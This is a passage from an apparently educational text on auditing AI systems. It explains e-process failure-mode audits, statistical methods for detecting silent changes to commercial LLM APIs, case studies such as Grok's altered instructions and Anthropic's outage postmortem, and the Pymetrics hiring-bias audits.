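Ajarra and Basu also prove limits on how few queries can be enough. The main quantity is the *star number*, *s*. It is the size of the largest collection of queries in which any single one could be the lone exception to an otherwise known pattern. An auditor can't rule out an exception without checking it, so the number of queries must be at least of the order of

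min(s, 1/ε)

where *ε* is the share of comparisons that the auditor is willing to get wrong. They prove that for some systems this is a strictly easier problem than reconstructing the whole model, which many earlier methods tried to do.

The experiments cover much less than the theory does. They used three standard datasets, on reoffending, credit and school students, with simple models and at most four groups in the real data. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's error was generally well below the error from measuring each group directly. Reconstructing the model sometimes did even better, with no error when the reconstruction was exact. No one has yet shown that the method works on a language model.

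The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. An ordinary service returns individual decisions. The auditor could easily work out the differences from these, but the provider would lose the secrecy the method is meant to protect. If the provider returns only differences, the auditor has to trust that they come from real decisions, although Ajarra and Basu also propose a version for providers that alter some answers.

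### Two claims about failure modes

A precise average can hide a serious failure. One system that extracts social information from hospital notes matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on whether a patient was high priority. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) used this system to test a method of searching for failure modes. Developers commonly search for failure modes with 10 to 50 cases, choosing each new case based on the last result and stopping when they feel they have seen enough. It is hard to say what such a search has proved.

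Zhou and colleagues set up two opposing claims. Let *V(S)* be the system's average score on a group of cases *S*, let *q* be the standard the system has to meet, and let *ε* be the smallest share of all cases a group can make up and still matter.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | Every group that is common enough meets the standard | V(S) ≥ q for every S with share ≥ ε |
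| The auditor's | Within *m* cases, the auditor will have settled on groups that fall below the standard | For some τ ≤ m, V(Sₜ) < q for every t ≥ τ |

Here *Sₜ* is the group from which the auditor draws case number *t*. Rejecting the claim made for the model means that a failure mode exists, and rejecting the auditor's claim means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The claim in this model is stronger than it looks, because any collection of cases counts as a group, even if nobody could describe what its members have in common. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same case and is wrong on 1% of all cases. A group containing those errors and enough other cases to make up 5% of the total has an error rate of 20%. The system therefore has a failure mode if the standard is 90% accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. But the auditor has to choose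 a group before seeing the answers, so in practice the search finds only failures that somebody can predict.

### Why repeated checking breaks ordinary tests

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test holds only if the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. If the auditor keeps checking the results as cases accumulate and stops at the first significant one, the rate rises to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and to 100% with no limit on the number of checks.

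Zhou and colleagues avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets on each case that the system will do worse than the standard. If the standard is 90% and the auditor suspects that a group's success rate is only 70%, each result multiplies the money by its probability at 70% divided by its probability at 90%:

- after a failure, 0.30/0.10 = 3
- after a success, 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78

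In general, after *t* cases the auditor has

Eₜ = product of p(Yₖ; q − δ) / p(Yₖ; q), for k = 1 to t

where *Yₖ* is the result of case *k* and *δ* is the suspected shortfall, here 20 points. A short audit might go like this.

| Case | Result | Money after the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | $0.78 |
| 2 | Failure | $2.33 |
| 3 | Failure | $7.00 |
| 4 | Success | $5.44 |
| 5 | Success | $4.23 |
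| 6 | Failure | $12.70 |
| 7 | Success | $9.88 |
| 8 | Failure | $29.64 |

At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the claim of adequate performance as soon as the total reaches 1/0.05, or $20. Here that happens at the eighth case. Three failures at the start would have been enough, because they bring the total to 3 × 3 × 3, or $27. Five failures and ten successes give $19.69, which is just short of the threshold.

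The threshold works because the bet is fair if the system exactly meets the standard. At a 90% success rate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which rounds to 1, and for a better system it is below 1. So an auditor who bets against an adequate system can't expect to make money, whatever groups they choose and whenever they stop. If more than one in twenty such auditors could turn $1 into $20, their average total would exceed $1. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general result, called Ville's inequality. When the claim is true, the chance that the total ever reaches *c* is at most 1/c. Statisticians call a running total with this guarantee an *e-process*.

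The auditor can now follow hunches, look at the total after every case and stop at any time. The auditor must still choose the group and the bet before seeing the result, and draw the case at random from within that group. Someone who picks out the hardest messages from patients over 80 is no longer testing that group's average. Invented cases weaken the conclusion for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failure mode found with generated cases may be rarer in real use than the minimum share.

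### Making better bets

A valid bet can still lose money when a group falls below the standard. Suppose the standard is 90% and the group's true success rate is 85%. An auditor who bets on 70% will usually lose money, because failures are too rare for their gains to offset the losses from successes. The auditor's money tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 81%. If the true rate is exactly 70%, it takes about 20 cases on average to reach $20.

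The auditor can estimate the suspected rate from earlier cases and adjust each new bet, rather than fix the rate in advance. Money lost early is also hard to win back. After 18 successes and two failures on harmless groups, the auditor is down to about 10 cents and needs five failures in a row instead of three. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the original stake among many bets that start at different times, so some of it is intact when the auditor finds the weak group.

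In the tests, the version with both improvements was the best at finding failures. On the hospital notes, the system scored 88% overall, above the 83% standard, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below it. Without a list of weak categories, the automated auditor learned from the text of the notes and questions where errors were likely, and increasingly sampled the least accurate categories. It also needed fewer cases than methods that fixed their sampling plan in advance, except for one that started with a list of some weak categories.

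In another test, the researchers simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew exactly where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

The same mathematics can improve estimates. *CELEUS* (2026) selects informative cases with higher probability and uses e-processes to build confidence intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks them. The method is useful when each case needs an expensive human judgement.

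### Why a pass proves less than a failure

To pass a system, the auditor bets instead that the groups now under test meet the standard. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do this usefully before case *m*, because the auditor might find a failure mode with the next group. Evidence builds slowly after that. If the auditor bets on a success rate of 98% against a standard of 90%, each success multiplies the money by only 1.09 and each failure divides it by 5. Reaching $20 takes at least 36 successes in a row, while three failures in a row are enough to reject the system.

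Even then, the auditor has shown only that this search did not settle on a failing group. In the simulated tests, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. Their statistics were correct, since the systems had passed those audits, but a reader could easily have concluded that the systems were robust.

A pass can support that broader conclusion if the auditor is good enough at finding failure modes. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two claims become exact opposites as *m* grows, provided the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists. An audit with only a few hundred cases can't rely on that guarantee, so what matters in practice is how likely the auditor was to find a failure mode within that many cases.

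Suppose half of all triage services have a serious failure mode and sound services always pass. If an auditor finds the failure mode in 80% of the services that have it, a pass lowers the chance that a service has it from 50% to 17%. If the auditor finds it in only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 47%. An auditor can estimate this detection rate by running the same search on systems with planted failures, although real failures may be harder to find.

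Others can confirm a failure without relying on the original auditor's skill. Once an audit has pointed to a weak group, anyone with access to the system can draw fresh cases from that group and count how many the system gets wrong. If the system falls below the standard again, the claim that it works for every group is false.

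## Repeated tests of live services to detect system changes

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Afterwards, the provider may retrain the model, reword its instructions, move requests to different hardware, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money (*quantisation*). Providers often do this without telling anyone. Any of these changes can make a measured gap or failure rate out of date, so somebody has to keep checking whether the system has changed.

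### Two companies explain what changed

In 2025, xAI acknowledged three episodes in which the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, changed in ways the company later disowned. In February, users noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see it because xAI made Grok's instructions public. The company's chief engineer said xAI removed the line once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

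On 14 May, someone changed Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and said it would publish its instructions.

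In July, an update to another part of Grok's code brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that they were live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which lines caused the behavior. Willison (2025) reproduces its list, which includes an instruction to reply "just like a human". Publishing instructions therefore helps outsiders only if the live system receives the published text and nothing else.

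Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure problems, rather than new instructions or a new model, degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, its software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests until a routine adjustment on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A separate configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the list of candidates.

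Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an outside auditor would need about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and the answer might still look fine. A user's actual requests weren't independent, because a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay there. On Google Cloud, the routing error affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so an auditor testing Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing.

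Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. When users of its programming tool Claude Code complained in 2026, the company again blamed specific technical causes, since fixed, according to Fortune (2026).

### Comparing two samples of answers

Answers vary from run to run even at temperature zero, so an auditor can't detect a change by sending one question twice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different outputs to the same input over 1,000 runs. The auditor needs a sample of answers from the time of the audit and another from later, collected with the same prompts and settings. The auditor then tests whether the samples are compatible with *P* = *Q*, where *P* is the distribution of answers in the first period and *Q* is the distribution in the second.

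A *permutation test* can check whether a service's answers have changed over time without assuming a particular distribution. If nothing has changed, the date on each answer is an arbitrary label, and shuffling the dates should make no difference.

1. Calculate a score, *S*, for how far apart the two samples are.
2. Put all the answers in one pile and deal them at random into two samples of the original sizes.
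3. Calculate the score for this random split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a random split scores at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is the share of random splits that score as high as the real one. If 3 of 1,000 do, p is 0.003, and the auditor has good evidence of a change. The auditor should take both samples at similar times of day, so that server load is about the same.

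The three methods below differ mainly in how they calculate the score, but also in what the service has to return and how much a check costs.

### Whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare complete answers. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the characters agree. The score adds the average agreement within each sample and subtracts twice the average agreement between them:

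score = (agreement within P) + (agreement within Q) − 2 × (agreement between P and Q)

Suppose old answers agree with one another at 30% of positions, new answers agree with one another at 34%, and old answers agree with new ones at 26%. The score is 0.30 + 0.34 − (2 × 0.26), or 0.12. If the system had not changed, all three figures would be about the same and the score would be close to zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median detection rate for quantised or otherwise altered models was 77.4%. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then used it on 31 commercial *endpoints*, each an address at which one company serves one model. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta has published, so the reference answers could come from the published model instead of an earlier period. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the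 reference. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-turbo did.

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but the cost of hourly checks on hundreds of endpoints adds up over a year.

### The probabilities of a single token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then picks one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as *log probabilities*, along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that these values can reveal a change from very little text. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. After repeating this to build up two samples, they calculate

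S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two samples. If a token is missing from a reply, the test uses the lowest log probability in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.

In an invented example with two tokens, the averages might look like this.

| Token | Probability in May | Probability in June | Log probability in May | Log probability in June | Difference |
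|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 61% | 55% | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Hi" | 25% | 29% | −1.40 | −1.24 | 0.16 |

The score is the average of the two differences, 0.13. A user would hardly notice the change, because "Hello" is still the most likely reply. But if the values normally vary by only 0.01 from one request to the next, the system has almost certainly changed. Three replies from each month would not be enough to detect this. There are only 20 ways to divide six replies into two groups of three, and two of them match the actual split by month, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With ten replies from each month, it can fall to about 1 in 92,000.

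In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues tested the single-token and whole-answer methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. With changed models as the positive cases, the AUC was 0.915 for the single-token method and 0.670 for the whole-answer method. The single-token method reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, and it could detect one step of further training on one conversation. The whole-answer method reliably detected deletion only when about half of the weights were removed.

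The letter "x" can reveal training on an unrelated subject because training usually adjusts all of a model's weights a little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin saw the same effect when they trained a model on computer code and detected the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles. Both methods were less effective at detecting LoRA, a cheaper form of training that makes much smaller adjustments.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They based alarms on the score itself rather than the p-value. Hourly tests at the 5% level would produce, on average, about 438 false alarms a year for a single endpoint that never changes. They compared each run of 24 replies with the previous run and reported a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The shift from "Hello" to "Hi"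 would not have met this threshold, so the field study was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these may be duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model. In another, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, so that change was probably superficial. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four providers whose responses the paper describes, two never answered and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

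The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, more than half of all endpoints would change at least once between the yearly audits that New York City requires for hiring tools. But the suspected changes were concentrated at certain providers, with nine on Fireworks' 14 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19.

At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost an estimated $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for whole answers. Both estimates assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour and combines many hours in one test. Monitoring tends to stop when it gets expensive. One volunteer project ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

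The main drawback is limited access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made the one-token check impossible there. A check on the first token can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers.

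### Inputs with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes the need for log probabilities. The method looks for *border inputs*, on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, so a very small change in the model can change which token it outputs.

The effect depends on temperature. If a model gives two tokens the raw scores z₁ and z₂, and no other token comes close, the probability of the first at temperature *T* is

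p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

With a tie, p₁ is 50%. Suppose an update raises z₁ by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p₁ rises to 51%, a change that would take thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of answers is enough. On an ordinary input, where the first token leads by 1 point, the same update at the same low temperature leaves p₁ at almost exactly 100%. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect on a tied input and impossible to detect on an untied one.

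To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and server noise make such inputs common enough to find, even though exact ties between the most likely answers should be extremely rare. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check needs only three answers per input.

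Using five inputs reduces false alarms. If an input is equally likely to produce either of two answers, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. This will happen for all five inputs at once in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

In laboratory tests, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best whole-answer test reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

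The follow-up searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. It found at least one on 76% of the endpoints with ordinary queries, and on 78% when it included models that had to reason before answering. These percentages show how widely the method could work rather than how often services change. The follow-up then monitored a separate selection of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, a redirect on 29 January 2026 of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

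| Method | What the service must return | Yearly cost of hourly checks | Field result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Text | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's models |
| Single token | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | Changes on 8 of 53 endpoints |

### A change is not always a decline

None of these tests shows whether a system got worse. If the probability that the clinic's triage service opens with "Hello" falls from 61% to 55%, its outputs have changed, but no patient is affected. If the service starts to recommend same-day care for mild headaches, its behaviour has changed. Missing the signs of meningitis would show a lost ability only if it happened however the clinic worded the request.

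*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers mistook these results for proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

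The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would appear to have become much worse at the task. In the coding test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers ran the text without removing them, so a program could fail even if the code was correct.

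Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test and found that accuracy had fallen from 84% to 51% by the June version. They attributed part of the fall to that version's weaker response to a request to reason step by step. This was still a large change for anyone who relied on the old prompt, and the formatting marks mattered to anyone whose software ran the code automatically. But neither result shows that the newer model had lost the underlying ability.

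Unlike the services in the monitoring studies, the two versions had different labels, so nobody had to discover the change. The same three researchers had earlier tested services that predate large language models and found significant shifts in a third of them.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much it matters. On a set of programming problems, Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some endpoints' answers were far apart because the endpoints failed in different ways.

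An alarm also does not identify the cause. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether resellers deliver the model that customers pay for. They ask the reseller and the original provider to make the same simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and compare how often each option comes up. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. But a changed setting can trigger the alarm even when the model is correct. Such an alarm is a false positive for a customer checking for fraud, but a correct detection for someone auditing the whole service, because the system did change.

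### Testing the service that people use

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents results from an October 2026 study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The study tested seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and sent them word for word.

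In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. This answers the main point of the objection if the web test was large enough and asked the same questions. Sending every question through both interfaces on the same day and counting the disagreements, as in a matched-pair test, would be the clearest check.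 Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the figure for Copilot may already be out of date.

The same dispute followed an earlier election test, in which experts rated half of the models' answers as inaccurate. Meta said Llama 2 was a model for developers, not something the public would consult about voting. The testers pointed out in the Las Vegas Sun that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were using the model.

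A change may affect only one interface to a system, so probes sent through another can miss it. xAI described the May change to Grok as a modification of the bot's instructions on X. An auditor who sent probes to the underlying model with different instructions would probably have missed it. Likewise, the vendor of a hiring tool may rewrite its scoring guide every month without changing the model. The auditor should send probes by the same route as real cases, with the deployer's instructions and filters in place. If that isn't possible, the auditor should name the interface tested and limit the report's conclusions to it.

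### From an alarm to a new audit

It makes sense to run the full tests when the cheap tests detect a change, because the cheap tests can't measure bias or brittleness and the full tests cost too much to run every hour.

1. During the audit, save the probes, the settings and every answer. Also collect a reference sample for the alarm.
2. Check the service hourly or daily, with a threshold strict enough that false alarms are rare.
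3. When the alarm goes off, take a fresh sample to confirm it, and ask the provider and the deployer what they changed.
4. Rerun the matched pairs and the tests with typing errors, formatting and tone. Use the original probes and add some new ones.
5. Compare the new results directly with the old ones.

A gap can be statistically significant in one round of tests and not in an earlier one even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose a hiring tool had a gap of 1.5 points in March and 2.0 points in June, each with a standard error of 0.8. Only the June gap is statistically significant, but the difference between the two gaps is just 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the samples are independent. Reusing the March probes in June lets the auditor compare the answers pair by pair, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

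The auditor should repeat the full tests on a fixed schedule even if the alarm has not gone off, because it could easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. It would also not go off if a bank raised its approval threshold from 70 to 75 while the model kept producing the same scores, or if the bank's applicants changed. The deployer should report any change to its own thresholds, instructions or filters when it makes one.

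## Hiring records compared with an earlier audit of the same vendor

Records of real decisions provide information that probes can't, but companies that sell hiring software rarely share them. Pymetrics is an exception. It opened its code to a team of researchers in 2020, and they concluded that the company tested its models for bias as it claimed. It later gave a second team the records of about 4 million real applications, and that team found racial disparities at dozens of positions.

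### Screening by computer game

Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play at least 12 short online games. The company designed the games, which have no winners or losers, to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, Pymetrics asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role to play the same games. A program then learns how their play differs from that of other people in Pymetrics's database, and applicants who play like the staff get high scores.

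Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tests it on a *bias group*, typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their gender and race, with equal numbers from each group. The model has to satisfy the four-fifths rule on these players. If it fails, the company looks for a combination of game features that passes. If the company finds none, it doesn't release a model.

### The 2020 audit

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists from Northeastern University checked whether the company did this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *cooperative audit* because outsiders worked with access that normally only insiders have. Four Pymetrics employees co-authored that paper, though the auditors say the company did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote the final report, *Auditing the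 pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without those employees.

Pymetrics paid for the audit under a contract that gave Northeastern University a $104,465 research grant. Wilson and colleagues say all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so the company couldn't make payment depend on a good result. They kept the right to publish unfavourable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they didn't say in advance which tests they would run. These terms protected the auditors from pressure over the result, but the company still had a say in what they would examine. According to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also had to promise not to work for a competitor.

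Pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. One was the blank template its data scientists start from, and the other seven came from finished projects for employers. Only one of the seven came with its training and test data, and the auditors spent most of their time on that notebook. Pymetrics had picked five of the others at random from the previous six months. The auditors assumed the material was genuine, and partly checked this by watching an employee build and release a model.

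| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Read the code | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender as inputs? | Read the code and examined the data | No |
| Can an employer get a biased model past the test? | Supplied manipulated staff data | They never managed it |
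| Can a careless or dishonest data scientist release a biased model? | Examined the release process | The software allows it, but a second person reviews each model |
| Does the treatment of missing game data distort the test? | Filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the test | Not enough to change the result |

For example, an employer might have one person play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 employees. Wilson and colleagues tried to exploit this kind of weakness, which requires more than black-box access, but every path through the code led to the bias test.

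The protection against dishonest staff is weaker because it depends on people. A data scientist has to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a colleague then reviews it. Wilson and colleagues judged this reasonable.

The test of missing data was the most detailed. Pymetrics replaces each missing value with the median for all players, which could misrepresent a group that plays differently from the rest. Wilson and colleagues found that groups often did play differently, and that some groups had more missing values. But when they filled in the bias group's missing data by other methods, the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

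The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed, within limits that they set out in detail. Before starting, they had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They didn't study whether the games predict job performance. They also didn't audit the company's yearly tests of models already in use, which matters a great deal for the comparison with the later study.

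Wilson and colleagues identified the main weakness of a bias group. Its members previously applied for other jobs and chose to state their race and gender, so they may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. The auditors couldn't check this directly. They considered the yearly tests on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, but their only evidence that the company ran these tests was its own statement.

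### Four million real applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and include each applicant's game results, score and recommendation. Pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper and remove confidential information but had no veto.

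On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, since the average position drew 2,404 applications and few employers could read them all.

They then tested each position separately, using only applicants who had stated their race and positions with at least 30 such applicants. They counted a position as showing adverse impact against a group if the group's selection rate was less than 80% of the top group's and the difference was statistically significant. They also applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

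| Group | Recommended, all positions merged | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 39,986 (25.87%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 2,081 (1.56%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 5,232 (0.82%) |

About 19 of the 82 positions received 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so an investigator with this list could start with those.

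In the paper, the percentages in the last column are shares of applications, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the same researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.70% for Black applicants and 18.53% for Asian applicants.

Many of these applications also succeeded. If the vendor's system had recommended every group at the top group's rate for the flagged positions, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. The 11,513 applications are 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants.

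The results look worse for some of the combinations that the 2020 audit left out. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase is probably an artefact, because the researchers compared each combination with the best of a larger number of groups, and the best result tends to rise by chance as the number of groups grows.

### How merging positions hides a gap

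Someone who saw only the merged rates in the table would find no adverse impact. The ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants. Researchers at Pymetrics published a similar merged analysis in 2023 and reached the same conclusion.

An invented example with two positions shows how this can happen.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
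|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both merged | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.93 |

The finance position clearly fails, but the warehouse position has four times as many applicants, so combining the two shrinks the gap. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out entirely, as in the earlier example of electricians and nurses.

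Bana told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the team found, roughly, that opposite gaps cancelled out. The published counts suggest that dilution mattered more. Only four of the 877 positions tested showed adverse impact against White applicants, so large gaps in that direction were rare, although smaller ones could still have offset some of the gaps in the opposite direction.

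Even merging only similar jobs usually hid the problem. Across computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 tested positions failed.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job. Pymetrics knew this. Its guide to fairness testing, which Wilson and colleagues quote in their final report, requires staff to repeat the calculation for every combination of position and location.

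However, more than half of the 1,746 positions had too few people to test separately for adverse impact against Black applicants. An auditor can address this by reporting the merged and separate results, along with the number of positions too small to test.

### Rerunning applications for other jobs

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted to know whether models from a single vendor keep rejecting the same people. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% got none, a figure based on only about 20 people.

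Some people will be unlucky every time even if each position decides independently. The expected share for *k* positions is

chance of no recommendation = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where *s₁* is the share of applicants that the first position recommends, and so on. With four positions that each recommend 58.2%, the chance is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers used each position's actual rate, and found more repeated rejection than independence would produce for every number of applications they examined.

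One likely reason is that Pymetrics stores game results and reuses them for 330 days. If someone applies for a second job in that time, a different model may score them, but it uses the same game results. Sometimes the model is also the same, because 42 models served more than one employer.

The records can't show how these applicants would have done if they had applied for other jobs. Someone with four rejections may simply have chosen four unsuitable jobs. The researchers therefore picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked Pymetrics to run their stored game results through 495 models, most of them for jobs these people had never applied for. This test changes the job and keeps the applicant the same, the reverse of the replays described earlier. It works because these models always give the same score to the same game results.

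The company's software had changed over the years, so the researchers got usable results for only 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models, though by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of all applicants might still not be recommended by any model.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each person, they took the models that had actually scored that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. They had to draw 25 models before the share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

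Even a good test would reject an unsuitable applicant more than once, so repeated rejection isn't necessarily unfair. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. The lack of such a measure doesn't affect their finding of adverse impact.

The researchers compared the hiring records with a résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues, where repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at Pymetrics may come from centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues wrote their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Employers who agree closely about real applicants could still respond almost independently to equally good résumés, so the comparison is weak evidence that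 sharing a vendor causes the excess.

### Why both results can be right

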